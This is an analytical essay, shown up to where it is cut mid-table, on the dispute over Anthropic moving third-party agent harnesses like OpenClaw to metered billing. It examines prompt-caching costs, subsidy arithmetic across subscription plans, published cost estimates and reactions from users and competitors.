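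Cherny's argument also depends on how much of their limits subscribers use. In firloop's Hacker News thread, one commenter guessed that plans are priced for people who use about 15% of what the limits allow. If that is right, and 5% of subscribers connect agents that run up to the limit, total use rises by 28%. If 20% do, it more than doubles. Anthropic would then have to add computers, raise the price or lower the limits. A higher price or lower limits would affect every subscriber, including those who use Claude only a couple of times a week. Moving the agents to metered billing leaves those people's plans unchanged.

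One objection in the same thread was that the plans already had session and weekly caps, which a subscriber could reach with Anthropic's own tools, for instance by using Claude Code's `/loop` command to repeat a prompt automatically. A commenter who did this regularly and had no interest in OpenClaw wrote, "The agent consuming those tokens is irrelevant." By this argument, Anthropic should lower the caps if they were too generous.

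Defenders answered that the caps were meant to allow bursts of heavy work. A cap low enough to make a round-the-clock agent affordable to serve could also stop a programmer in the middle of a busy afternoon. Another commenter suggested making continuous use count more heavily against the limit, whichever program it came from, which would slow agents down while still allowing people to work in bursts. The reply was that Anthropic could charge by the token instead. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the charge should depend on who made the harness.

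### Who should get the discount

Some defenders think Anthropic is entitled to charge more for outside harnesses simply because they are not its own. After the January block, a developer argued in 12 Grams of Carbon's *Anthropic Did Not Make a Mistake in Cutting Off Third-party Clients* that a business can reasonably lose money to build up its own products, but that losing money to build up a competitor is "completely beyond the pale". Subscribers who use Claude Code also help Anthropic improve the product in return, for example by giving it a record of which suggestions they accept and reject.

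The developer's example was Cursor, the code editor. It started as a small project that sent business to the big model companies. Meanwhile it collected data on how people used it, and it now trains models that compete with theirs. The developer suspected that Anthropic saw OpenCode as the next Cursor. (The developer's own company was also building a coding agent and had decided against imitating Claude Code, so the block hurt some of its rivals.)

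This argument fits OpenCode, which was selling a $200 plan, better than OpenClaw, which is free. In *What's Anthropic up to?*, jasonp extended it to OpenClaw. He expected models to become much alike, with a few exceptions, so that the profit would go to whoever made the best harness. If so, any popular harness is a competitor, even a free one, and Anthropic has no reason to subsidise it. He also thought Anthropic could serve people more cheaply through its own software, though he was guessing about how Claude Code works internally.

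Cherny said Anthropic made the change for engineering reasons. These two writers defend competition as a reason in its own right, so part of their case would hold even if Anthropic had had plenty of capacity. But in doing so they concede much of what the critics allege.

Others thought the old price could not last. Thorsten Ball, who works on the rival coding agent Amp, wrote in *Joy and Curiosity 69* that he had assumed everybody knew $200 was not the real price of the tokens people were getting. Miessler (2026), in *Inference Costs Are Not Sustainable*, took Anthropic to be honestly bringing its charges into line with costs. He had just used a quarter of his weekly Max allowance in a few hours in Claude Code. His experience fits a general shortage, but it also shows how quickly one person could use up a plan's allowance without a third-party tool.

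### Steinberger's charge

Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features "into their closed harness" and then locking out open source. He found the timing suspicious. One subscriber quoted by InfoWorld made a similar point about Claude Cowork, which subscriptions still covered and which does some of the same jobs as OpenClaw.

When someone argued that no vendor could honestly offer this kind of use at a flat rate, Steinberger listed companies whose subscriptions already worked in OpenClaw, including MiniMax, Alibaba and his new employer, OpenAI. His OpenAI example became stronger a month later, when Sam Altman announced on 2 May that people could sign in to OpenClaw with a ChatGPT account and use their subscription there, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend* (2026). OpenAI evidently thought the new subscribers would be worth the extra computing.

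The Decoder doubted that the comparison with OpenAI was fair. Anthropic probably carried most of OpenClaw's traffic, since it had the strongest models at the time and Steinberger had built the program around Claude. A vendor with few OpenClaw users can be generous at little cost. When asked whether OpenAI could hold its prices under similar demand, Steinberger said, "We're working on it". A former employee of several leading labs told Axios that Anthropic stressed efficiency in running its models, while OpenAI assumed that Altman could always raise more capital. OpenAI's choice therefore shows that a company could decide to pay for this use, but not that Anthropic had spare computing capacity.

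Steinberger was less harsh than his best-known line suggests. He called the change "sad for the ecosystem" and credited Cherny with softening it. The latest OpenClaw release included Cherny's caching improvements, which would lower bills for people who moved to the API.

Kilo, which makes a competing coding tool, made a more detailed version of the charge in May. Its *The Subsidy Was Never About You* (2026) argued that a token costs the same to process whichever program sent it, so a price that depends on the program must serve some other purpose, which Kilo said was to get data. When people work in Claude Code, Anthropic can see their prompts and corrections, and it can train models on them if the subscriber has allowed this. The 12 Grams of Carbon developer had counted the same data as a fair return for the discount, so the two largely agree on what Anthropic gains but disagree about whether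 that justifies the rule. Kilo called ending the subsidy "a legitimate business decision" and objected mainly to Anthropic presenting the May plan as a simplification when it was a price rise for heavy users.

Armin Ronacher, a programmer and friend of Steinberger's, wrote in *Gaslighting Openness* (2026) that large companies were "learning to close doors behind them" and describing access as irresponsible. He was writing in June about Apple and about Anthropic's restrictions on its newest models, not about OpenClaw. But his complaint that Anthropic trained on public works and then stopped open-source developers from learning from its models explains some of the anger. People who believe Anthropic owes something to open source will not accept that it may treat an open-source harness like any other competitor.

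### What subscribers thought they had bought

Many subscribers cared less about Anthropic's motives. They believed they had bought a certain amount of use and could choose which program to use it in. One who paid $200 a month wrote in the thread under Steinberger's Hacker News comment, "I should be able to use it in a way that works for me."

rogs (2026), in *Anthropic is pushing away its paying customers*, gives the fullest account of what this meant for one person. The programmer paid $100 a month for Max and had OpenClaw looking after a calendar and several open-source projects through Telegram. Other software connected the same plan to Emacs, a text editor. Moving all of it to other models took only a couple of hours, with the help of an employer that provided access to them. What angered rogs was having less than a day's notice, and having to do it at all, because Anthropic had changed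 a service that the programmer was already paying for. The credit and the offer of a refund did not alter that.

Defenders of the change on Hacker News compared subscribers who used third-party tools to diners who fill a box with sushi to take home from an all-you-can-eat restaurant. The comparison is weak because Claude plans have a weekly cap, and a subscriber who stays under it has taken no more than the plan allowed. A better defense is that setting a maximum is different from promising that amount every week. Whether Anthropic promised the full amount depends on what it told people when they signed up.

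Some critics did not dispute the shortage. Brian Vasquez, an AI developer quoted by InfoWorld, thought Anthropic had sold more capacity than it had and was making customers pay for its misjudgment. Jared Tate, another developer, said he would cancel his subscriptions, then acknowledged Cherny's explanation. Tate had cut his token use by having Anthropic store his text for an hour and setting OpenClaw's periodic check, called a heartbeat, to run every 55 minutes, just before the stored text expired.

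Some users objected to the price. In *Are tokens the new hours?* (2026), Stark said that the cost of running his OpenClaw agent on Claude had gone from $200 a month to between $50 and $100 a day, or $1,500 to $3,000 over thirty days. He was willing to pay more than $200, but he wanted a fixed monthly amount. Anthropic's metered billing couldn't offer that, because a spending cap limits the bill only by stopping the agent. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), some users reported costs 10 to 50 times higher, and hobbyists and people working alone were the most exposed.

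The price also affected people whose harnesses use few tokens. Mario Zechner's Pi, on which OpenClaw is built, has four tools and a system prompt of under 1,000 tokens. *Pi* (2026), an essay about the harness, describes its Claude users as paying twice, once for the plan and again for the tokens they use in Pi. The reviewer Pawel Jozefiak wrote, "I love Pi, but I can't use it." Only people who keep the plan for other work actually pay twice. But if Anthropic's concern was waste, Pi doesn't fit that rationale well, because the rule covered it regardless of how many tokens it used.

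The monthly API credits that Anthropic introduced in October have since reduced bills for Max and Team subscribers, and OpenAI copied the credits within weeks, as Willison reported. Someone with Stark's costs would use up a $200 credit in two to four days.

### Open and local models

A third group thought the remedy was to stop depending on Anthropic. On 27 March, a week before Cherny's announcement, the model-sharing company Hugging Face published *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), a guide for people who had lost access to Claude in their agents. The guide, whose first author is Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, recommends open models, which anyone can download and run. If one company raises its prices for hosting such a model, the user can get the same model from another or run it at home.

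Hugging Face's guide says the quick option is to pay a company to host a large open model such as GLM-5, which usually costs a fraction of what Claude does. Hugging Face sells access to hosting companies, so this advice also brings it business. Users can instead run a smaller model on their own computers, and the guide suggests a version of Qwen3.5 that works on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. They then pay nothing for tokens, have no rate limit, and need not send their email and files to a model company.

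Running a model at home has its own costs. ashkrit (2026), a software blogger who recommends having local models as a fallback, warns that they replace the monthly fee with spending on hardware, maintenance and engineers' time. The Forrester analyst whose OpenClaw agent had become too expensive looked into buying a computer for it in April. Apple's Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory was back-ordered by about five months, and Apple had stopped selling the 512-gigabyte version. The graphics card in the analyst's gaming PC had only 24 gigabytes of memory. The analyst concluded that people should aim to own their assistants, but for the time being rented a different model, Kimi 2.5.

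Quality was the other difficulty with local models. One person in firloop's thread ran a small Gemma 4 model on an ordinary gaming PC and got results like those of the best cloud models 12 to 16 months earlier. Another compared a local model to the previous year's Sonnet and said it missed leaps of understanding that Opus made. Kimi 2.5 was closer to Claude, but a third commenter said it ran at two tokens a second on a new Apple machine when read from disk. At that speed, a 1,000-token reply takes more than eight minutes.

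Even hosted open models need to be tested in the harness they will be used with. In May, the coding agent Cline's developers tested four of them in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks. Kimi K2.6 scored 55.1% in Cline, 45.5% in Pi and 37.1% in OpenCode, according to *Pi*. Someone who leaves Claude may therefore have to change harness too.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, expects open models to take on automated and low-cost work while the leading labs' agents remain the main tools for skilled work. The Forrester analyst divided work between Kimi and Claude in much the same way. An open model is therefore a realistic replacement for people who want an assistant to sort email and keep a calendar, but it is less useful to those who chose OpenClaw because it gave them Opus at a fixed price.

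### Where the views part

Much of the argument comes down to four questions.

1. **Does the same work cost Anthropic more when it comes through a third-party harness?** Cherny and Luo say that it can, because of caching. Kilo says that a token is a token. If a well-made harness costs no more than Claude Code, the engineering case covers OpenClaw at its most wasteful but not Pi.
2. **How large was the subsidy, and who paid for it?** Heavy users clearly got tokens for much less than the API price. That price includes whatever margin Anthropic makes, so the discount could be large without costing the company as much as it appears to.
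3. **Was Anthropic short of capacity, or was it holding back competitors?** Both could be true. The order of events matters here, and so does the way Anthropic treated heavy use of its own tools.
4. **What had Anthropic promised its subscribers?** rogs describes a service that changed after the customer had paid. The 12 Grams of Carbon developer says that the terms had never allowed a Claude Code login in other programs.

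## Whether third-party tools cost more to serve

Boris Cherny's technical argument for the April rule was about prompt caching. VentureBeat quoted him in May calling third-party services "really hard for us to do sustainably", and explained that such tools bypassed the caching that makes flat-rate plans affordable. This argument justifies different treatment only if the same work takes more of Anthropic's computing when it comes from OpenClaw than when it comes from Claude Code. How long an agent runs is a separate matter, since any harness that works all night will use a lot of computing.

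### Why most of each request is old text

A language model keeps nothing between requests, so a harness resends the whole conversation at each step. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a page for Claude Code users, explains that most of each request is therefore identical to the one before it.

OpenClaw works the same way, and its prompts can contain a lot of text before the user types anything. Users can install skills, which are text files with instructions for a particular kind of task. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw puts the text of every enabled skill into the system prompt of every request, whether or not the agent uses it.

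Prompt caching saves Anthropic from processing all of this again. Its servers keep the processed form of a prompt for a while and reuse it when a later request begins with the same text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* in the API documentation, the match has to be exact and start at the beginning, and the servers process everything after the first difference anew. They process the tool definitions first, then the system prompt, then the messages. Adding a message at the end therefore leaves the stored text usable, but even a small change to the first tool definition makes all of it unusable.

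The harness also has to mark where the stored text should end, and a badly placed mark can prevent the text from being reused. In Anthropic's example, a program puts the current time in the last block of its prompt and marks that block. The time changes with each request, so the servers find no match, even though everything before that block is the same. The customer pays to store the prompt on every request and never reuses it.

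By default, the stored text expires after five minutes, counted from the start of a request. If Claude takes four minutes to write a reply, the harness has about one minute left to send the next request. Each use restarts the timer at no extra charge, and the harness can be set to use a one-hour limit instead.

### What a hit and a miss cost

For Opus 4.6, the model most OpenClaw users wanted in April, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists these prices:

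| Kind of token | Price per million | Multiple of the input price |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | $5.00 | 1 |
| Input written to the five-minute cache | $6.25 | 1.25 |
| Input written to the one-hour cache | $10.00 | 2 |
| Input read from the cache | $0.50 | 0.1 |
| Output | $25.00 | 5 |

Suppose an agent has a context of 100,000 tokens and sends it 50 times in the course of a task. Without caching, that is 5 million tokens of input, which cost $25. With caching, the first request writes the context to the cache for 62.5 cents, and the other 49 read it for 5 cents each. The total is about $3.08. (A real context would grow as the agent worked, and the output would cost extra.)

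If something near the top of the prompt changes with every request, the agent's 50 cache writes cost $31.25, which is more than the same requests would cost with caching switched off.

Occasional cache misses also raise the cost. If a share *m* of requests misses the cache completely and the rest hit, the average request costs 0.1 + 1.15*m* times the uncached price. The input bill doubles when *m* reaches about 0.087, or roughly one miss in every eleven or twelve requests, so a harness with a 91% hit rate can have about twice the input bill of one that never misses.

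These figures are prices, and Anthropic has not published its computing costs for a hit or a miss. The price of a read is also partly a commercial decision. On some newer models it is a smaller share of the input price, at 5% on Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Fable 5.1. A miss therefore costs 25 times as much as a hit on Opus 5.5 and 50 times as much on Fable 5.1, compared with 12.5 times on Opus 4.6. If prices follow computing costs at all closely, the gap in serving costs between a harness that uses the cache well and one that uses it poorly has widened since April.

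### Waking up after the cache has expired

In April, OpenClaw's heartbeat ran every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for subscription logins. These intervals were poorly matched to these expiry times. OpenClaw later clarified that the one-hour interval applied only if the user had not set one. The May edition of OpenClaw's *Prompt caching* gives the five-minute cache as the default for users with an API key, but gives no default for subscription logins.

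When the agent is otherwise idle, a five-minute cache expires long before the next heartbeat, so the conversation history has to be written to the cache again at each heartbeat, even if the agent finds nothing to do. For a history of about 100,000 tokens, which OpenClaw's documentation gave as typical, each write costs 62.5 cents.

| Schedule | Cache lifetime | Input cost per idle day on Opus 4.6 |
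|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes | Five minutes | $30.00 |
| Every hour | Five minutes | $15.00 |
| Every 30 minutes | One hour | $2.40, after a first write of $1 |
| Every 55 minutes | One hour | $1.31, after a first write of $1 |

Without caching, the first two schedules would cost $24 and $12. The five-minute cache therefore raises the bill by 25% for an agent that is mostly idle. When the agent wakes and finds work, its later steps run soon enough to read the stored text, so caching saves money again.

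The hourly default caused problems even for users who chose the one-hour cache, because the stored text expired just as the next wake-up came. Jared Tate's 55-minute schedule avoided this, and OpenClaw's May page uses the same interval in its sample settings. The current edition of OpenClaw's *Prompt caching* now applies the advice to the scheduled jobs that replaced the heartbeat, and warns that a job that starts a new session each time does not keep another conversation's text in the cache.

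*Saving 52% on Claude API Costs with Cache Optimization* describes how the owner of an always-on OpenClaw assistant went through 30 days of conversation data and found in March that the heartbeat had been keeping the wrong cache alive. This is a single case, and the assistant ran on the API, not on a Claude plan.

Claude Code now uses the one-hour cache for subscribers within their plan limits, both in the main conversation and in `claude -p` and Agent SDK runs. It uses the five-minute cache for people with an API key and for subscribers who have moved on to paid extra usage. A subscriber who returns to Claude Code after a 40-minute break can therefore carry on from stored text, while a harness on the five-minute setting would make Anthropic process the whole conversation again. That is a real difference in cost, though OpenClaw users could remove much of it by changing one setting.

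### What the studies measured

Three studies from 2026 put numbers on parts of this. None of them compares OpenClaw with Claude Code on the same model.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 programming tasks, each a real bug report with tests to check the fix. Every model used the same open-source harness, OpenHands, and tried each task four times. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, mostly because they kept sending their history back to the model.

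Bai and colleagues also broke down Claude Sonnet 4.5's costs by token type. Cache reads were the largest cost in every phase, from setup to the final checks, even though Anthropic charges fifty times as much for an output token as for one read from the cache. The cost of even a well-cached agent therefore depends on the length of its context as well as its cache hit rate.

Chance also had a large effect on cost. On average, the most expensive of the four attempts at a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and it sometimes used up to 30 times as many tokens. The costlier attempts often went back over the same files without solving more tasks. Anyone comparing two harnesses by two users' bills could easily mistake this variation for a difference between the harnesses.

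The best figures for Claude Code come from Peng, Lin and Lee's *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026). They analysed four weeks of logs from May and June for one developer at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, who used Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and paid through the API. The developer's 31,901 requests contained 15.3 billion input tokens, 99.3% of which came from the cache. They calculated that caching cut the cost by 88.6%. At Anthropic's prices, the four weeks come to about $8,800 with caching and $77,000 without it.

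That developer's requests averaged about 480,000 tokens, but long prompts are not necessarily expensive. On Opus, reading 480,000 tokens from the cache costs 24 cents, while processing and storing 100,000 new ones costs 62.5 cents. The length of OpenClaw's requests, which Fuli Luo had criticised for exceeding 100,000 tokens, therefore doesn't by itself show that they were expensive.

Long conversations also raise the cache hit rate. On average, each of the developer's requests added only about 3,400 new tokens to a very long conversation. In a conversation of 50,000 tokens, the same addition would limit the hit rate to about 93%, however good the harness was.

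For the following four weeks the developer used OpenCode, and 86.4% of the input came from the cache. The developer had also switched to GLM, an open model, running on the company's own machines with a different caching system. The lower figure could come from any of these changes, so it isn't clear evidence against third-party harnesses.

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, come closest to isolating the harness. They ran OpenClaw and six other harnesses on 350 programming tasks, with three models and three runs of each combination. These are the averages with the model GLM 5.1:

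| Harness | Tasks solved | Cost of all 350 tasks | Input read from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | $389 | 94.1% |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | $338 | 92.0% |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | $391 | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | $513 | 93.7% |
| nanobot | 68.7% | $525 | 87.7% |
| Meta-Harness, evolved from GenericAgent | 65.7% | $190 | 72.2% |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | $86 | 66.8% |

OpenClaw's cache hit rate was high, at 92.0% with GLM 5.1 and above 97% with the other two models, while nanobot's ranged from 65.1% to 87.7%. At Anthropic's prices, a 92% hit rate would cut the cost of input to about 19% of the uncached price, and a 97.4% rate would cut it to 13%. The Claude Code developer's 99.3% corresponds to 11%. On these figures, OpenClaw would cost somewhat more per input token than Claude Code, but not many times more.

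GenericAgent has the lowest hit rate in the table but also by far the lowest cost, so a provider that looked only at hit rates would penalise the cheapest harness in the study. It sends much less text. The study's figures imply roughly 100 million input tokens for GenericAgent over the 350 tasks, compared with about 860 million for OpenClaw. GenericAgent also solved fewer tasks, but its cost per solved task was 39 cents, compared with $1.36 for OpenClaw.

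These results don't settle what OpenClaw cost Anthropic in the spring. Zheng and colleagues tested a later version on other companies' models, using tasks that ran without long pauses. A personal assistant may wait hours between messages and carry a conversation that goes back weeks, and the expiry problem is worst in those conditions.

No one has published OpenClaw's pre-April cache hit rate on Claude plans, or the average for subscribers who use Claude Code. A fair comparison would need that average, because the Pegatron developer may have been unusually steady. Anthropic's servers count the tokens read from and written to the cache on every request, so the company must have had both sets of figures when it made the rule, and publishing them would have answered much of the criticism.

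### Cherny's repairs

OpenClaw supported prompt caching but kept changing text that had to stay the same for caching to work. VentureBeat's word "bypassed" is too strong, because OpenClaw's *Prompt caching* (2026) already described the feature and its settings on 24 February.

The release notes for version 2026.4.5, which OpenClaw (2026) published in early April, show what needed fixing. They thank Cherny and another contributor, vincentkoc, for a group of six changes to the code, without separating their work. Among other things, the changes:

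- put tools from outside programs in a fixed order, since the same tools in a different order no longer match the stored text
- removed a second list of tools that OpenClaw had been adding to the system prompt
- kept images from earlier in the conversation in a form that the cache could match
- added a display of cache use, so that users could see when something was wrong

Another of the six changes concerned compaction, the shortening of a conversation that has grown too long. OpenClaw had been removing the oldest entries first. This kept the recent entries, which an assistant mostly needs, but it altered the start of the prompt, so Anthropic had to process the rest again. After the change, OpenClaw removed later entries and left the start in place.

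Steinberger acknowledged the help. The work supports Cherny's technical complaint, since these changes would have been unnecessary if OpenClaw had been caching well. It also shows that contributors could fix several of the faults with ordinary code changes. The release came out at almost the same time as the cut-off, so the public never saw how the repaired program would have behaved on Claude plans under the old rule.

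The six changes did not fix every problem. A post on the xiaoxiaotu blog, written in April by a user's OpenClaw agent, examines a reply that wrote 468,000 tokens to the cache. The agent compared the requests byte by byte and found that OpenClaw had altered the system prompt and earlier parts of the conversation. At Opus 4.6 prices, writing those tokens to the cache cost $2.93, while reading them from the cache would have cost 23 cents.

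### A fault of particular programs

Critics can reply that poor caching is a defect in some programs, and that whether Anthropic wrote a program is a poor guide to whether it has the defect. The harness study supports them. All seven harnesses came from outside Anthropic, and with one of the models their hit rates ranged from 65.1% to 97.4%. Claude Code can also lose the benefit of caching. On most models, its users lose the stored text if they switch models or change how hard the model should think mid-conversation. Summarizing an old session is expensive too, because the stored text has expired and Claude has to process all of it again.

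Anthropic's better argument is that it has more control over Claude Code than over OpenClaw. When Claude Code's cache hit rate falls, its developers can find and fix the problem. To fix the same problem in OpenClaw, they would have to persuade its maintainers to make the change, then wait for users to update a program that anyone can modify.

Keeping a cache working also takes more than six changes. OpenClaw's current caching page describes dozens of precautions. OpenClaw now prepares an image the same way each time it sends it, and cuts long tool results to the same length each time. The agent's list of tools also stays the same whether a person or a scheduled job started the turn, since a difference there would make the whole prompt miss the cache. Each precaution guards against a mistake that would show up in the bill but not in the agent's answers, so users on a fixed-price plan would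 have little reason to look for it.

So Cherny was probably right about OpenClaw as it was in early 2026, although nobody outside Anthropic can say how much more it cost to serve. The rule covered third-party harnesses as a group, and the evidence about them is much weaker. Anthropic could have dealt with waste more directly by counting cache hits and misses against plan limits in proportion to their API prices. A wasteful harness would then have used up its user's allowance sooner, and Anthropic would not have had to identify which program sent each request.

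The caching argument applies least to the route through Claude Code. When OpenClaw passes work to `claude -p`, Claude Code assembles the request and specifies the one-hour cache, although OpenClaw still supplies part of the text. Anthropic later let this route draw on plan limits while direct logins stayed on extra usage, a distinction roughly consistent with a concern about caching.

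## How large the subsidy was and who paid for it

Even a harness that caches perfectly can make a fixed-price plan lose money if enough people run it all day. This happens sooner if other subscribers use more of their allowance.

### A plan with 100 subscribers

Imagine a plan that costs $100 a month. A subscriber who uses everything the limits allow costs the company $500 to serve, and the cost falls in proportion for anyone who uses less. The company therefore breaks even on a subscriber who uses 20% of the allowance. Suppose it has 100 subscribers:

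| Subscribers | Share of limits used | Fees | Cost to serve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 light users | 5% | $6,000 | $1,500 | +$4,500 |
| 30 regular users | 20% | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| 10 heavy users | 60% | $1,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |
| All 100 | 15% on average | $10,000 | $7,500 | +$2,500 |

The light users' fees cover the $2,000 the company loses on the heavy users, with $2,500 left over. Economists call this a cross-subsidy.

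If some of the regular users connect an agent that runs until it reaches the weekly cap, each of them goes from using 20% of the allowance to 100% and costs the company another $400 a month. Six such users reduce the surplus to $100, and a seventh turns it into a $300 loss. With fifteen, the company loses $3,500 a month, even though the other 85 subscribers haven't changed their usage and nobody has exceeded a limit.

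More generally, let *P* be the price, *C* the cost of serving someone who uses the whole allowance, *u* the average share of the allowance used at the start, and *v* the average share used by the people who switch to constant use, before they switch. The plan loses money once the proportion of subscribers who switch exceeds (*P*/*C* − *u*)/(1 − *v*). In the example, that is 0.05/0.8, or 6.25%.

With fifteen agents running, the company would have to charge everyone $135 to break even, or it could lower the limits instead. A 44% cut would end the loss and barely affect the ten heavy users in an average week. To get the original $2,500 back, the company would have to cut the limits by 64%, and the heavy users would lose two-fifths of what they normally use.

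### Why the caps don't settle the matter

Critics asked why it matters which program uses up an allowance that Anthropic has already capped. Apart from differences in caching, it doesn't matter, because in the example a person who leaves Claude Code running until the weekly cap costs the same $500 as an OpenClaw user who does so. The program only helps predict who will reach the cap, and that prediction is useful only if Anthropic set the limits on the assumption that few people would.

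Anthropic's fixed prices apparently relied on most subscribers using much less than their allowance. The blogger Alderson recalls that when Anthropic introduced weekly caps in 2025, it said they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. He used about half of the weekly allowance on his own $200 Max plan, and thought it would be hard to use that much without injuring his wrists. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, Anthropic's old fixed-price seats for businesses also paid off only if most people used a small fraction of what they were entitled to. Anthropic has since replaced those seats with a lower fee plus metered use.

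Typical use is far below the limits. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, ran long coding and agent tasks on each plan until it reached the weekly limits. In June it put a fully used $200 Claude plan at about $8,000 a month in API prices, TechSpot reported. Codesota (2026) lists the firm's figures for the smaller plans as $2,000 for the $100 plan and $400 for Pro. Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code in businesses at about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month, with 90% of users below $30 a day. The average developer would therefore use 2% to 3% of what the $200 plan allows, or 8% to 13% of what the $100 plan allows.

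These are employees whose companies pay by the token, and people who choose a $200 plan probably use more. Their use has also been rising. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave averages of $6 a day and $50 to $60 a month with the Sonnet 4 model. Office workers who don't write code use much less than programmers. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that those on Claude's Enterprise plan average under $75 a month.

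So Anthropic had reason to worry about a program that made constant use easy. But the program someone uses is a crude predictor of how much they use Claude. Under the April rule, an OpenClaw user who made three requests a day had to pay by usage, while a subscription still covered a programmer who ran Claude Code in a loop all night.

### Five thousand dollars a month

The best-known estimate of the subsidy, published about a month before the April rule, is that a $200 Claude plan could use up to $5,000 in compute. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* traces the estimate to a Forbes article about the code editor company Cursor. Cursor's internal analysis had found that the plan could use up to $2,000 in compute in 2025. The $5,000 figure came from a different source, an unnamed person who had seen analyses of Anthropic's spending.

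Alderson argues that these sources confused API prices with computing costs. Cursor competes with Claude Code and has to buy Claude at or near API prices, so $5,000 is roughly what the same use would have cost Cursor. The figure is a good estimate of the cost at API prices. SemiAnalysis's figure of $8,000 is higher, but limits and models had changed by June.

Some individual bills are also in this range. Tabbara, who runs the software company Upbound, looked at one unusually heavy user, an engineer who had moved from a $125 seat on a Team plan to OpenCode and the API. The engineer was doing roughly the same work as before and now averaged about $5,500 a month. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison, who calls himself a power user, puts his own use at about $1,000 a month with each company.

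(Alderson's own check of the $5,000 contains a slip. He takes someone who claimed to use 150 to 200 million tokens a day, prices this at $400 to $600 a day, and treats it as matching $5,000 a month, though over thirty days it comes to $12,000 to $18,000. He also assumes that a tenth of the tokens are output, which is a lot for a coding agent. At the 57 cents per million tokens that Peng and colleagues measured for the Pegatron developer, the same use would cost about $2,600 to $3,400 a month.)

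The May credit gives another estimate. Anthropic planned to replace programmatic use of the $200 plan with a $200 credit at API prices, which Theo Browne called a 25-fold cut. That implies the plan had allowed $5,000 of use. Browne may have had the Forbes figure in mind, so the two estimates may not be independent. SemiAnalysis's measurements imply a 20-fold cut for people who used all of a Pro or $100 Max plan, and a 40-fold cut for those who used all of the $200 plan. Browne's number was therefore reasonable for someone who used the whole allowance. A subscriber whose scripts used a tenth of the $200 plan would have seen a fourfold cut.

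### Five thousand dollars a day

A much larger estimate came from a post by Aakash Gupta, who writes a newsletter for product managers. He wrote that one OpenClaw agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of tokens in a day. The Next Web published the range on 4 April without naming a source, and said that such usage under a $200 plan was an unsustainable transfer of costs to Anthropic.

No subscription could have covered $1,000 to $5,000 of usage a day, which comes to $30,000 to $150,000 over thirty days. The whole monthly allowance on the $200 plan was worth about $8,000 in June, and an agent that used $1,000 a day would have reached the weekly cap in under two days. Even the 10- to 50-fold increases that some users reported would mean only $67 to $333 a day on a $200 plan. The Next Web's article also gives an API price for Opus 4.6 that is three times the real one.

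A badly broken agent running nonstop could spend $1,000 a day through the API. At the average price the Pegatron developer paid, $1,000 buys about 1.75 billion tokens, more than three times what that very heavy user used in a day. To spend that much, an agent with a 100,000-token context and working caching would have to call Opus every six or seven seconds, day and night. If caching failed completely, one call a minute would be enough, and a call every eleven seconds would bring the daily bill to $5,000. Users and journalists reported daily OpenClaw bills of $25 to about $110.

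### What the tokens cost Anthropic

Anthropic has not published how far its API prices exceed the cost of serving its models. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) notes that the company's October filing for a stock market listing gives neither the number of tokens it processed nor the cost per token. Strauss and O'Reilly want regulators to require disclosure of both figures, much as oil producers must report the cost of a barrel.

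Alderson estimated Anthropic's cost from the prices of open models. Competing companies charge about a tenth of the Opus 4.6 price for Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, and they have to cover their computing costs from that. If Opus needs about as much computing as these models, $5,000 worth of tokens costs Anthropic about $500. That is a big assumption, because Anthropic has not said how large Opus is. For cached text, which makes up most of an agent's input, the Kimi price Alderson quotes is 14% of Anthropic's.

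SemiAnalysis calculated that Anthropic breaks even on the $200 plan at about 10% use, and on the two smaller plans at about 20%. Full use of the $200 plan would cost $8,000 at API prices, so 10% use would cost $800, four times the fee. The thresholds therefore imply that tokens cost Anthropic a quarter of the API price. DSHR's Blog (2026) rejects this fourfold markup as implausible. With a twofold markup, the $200 plan would lose money above 5% use. SemiAnalysis had raised its estimate of the gross margin on the API to 85% or more by July, according to the newsletter Fireside Alpha (2026).

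Codesota estimates Anthropic's costs from its subscription prices. It assumes that a subscriber who uses the whole $200 plan costs Anthropic no more than the fee, so serving $8,000 worth of tokens costs at most $200, or 2.5% of the API price. Codesota treats this assumption as cautious, but it is closer to the most optimistic one available, because the dispute is about whether such subscribers lose Anthropic money.

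Anthropic sold $1,000 of extra usage for $700 in its largest bundle, so unless it was willing to lose money on that bundle, serving those tokens cost no more than 70% of the API price. This upper limit isn't certain, because some customers who pay in advance never use everything they bought, and the bundle could therefore be profitable even if the tokens cost more to serve.

Anthropic's accounts give a tighter limit on the cost of serving customers. Sacra calculates that second-quarter revenue was 2.08 times what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure. That spending also covered other work, so serving customers cost at most 48 cents per dollar of revenue. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so 48% is probably a fair ceiling for the API too. PitchBook (2026) estimated a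 gross margin of only 44% for the same quarter, but that figure covers the whole company, including both the API and the subscription plans. The analyst Evans (2026) considers it clear that running the models is profitable before other costs.

For a $200 plan used to its limit, at SemiAnalysis's $8,000, the estimates compare as follows:

| Basis | Serving cost as a share of API price | Monthly cost to Anthropic | Use at which the plan breaks even |
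|---|---|---|---|
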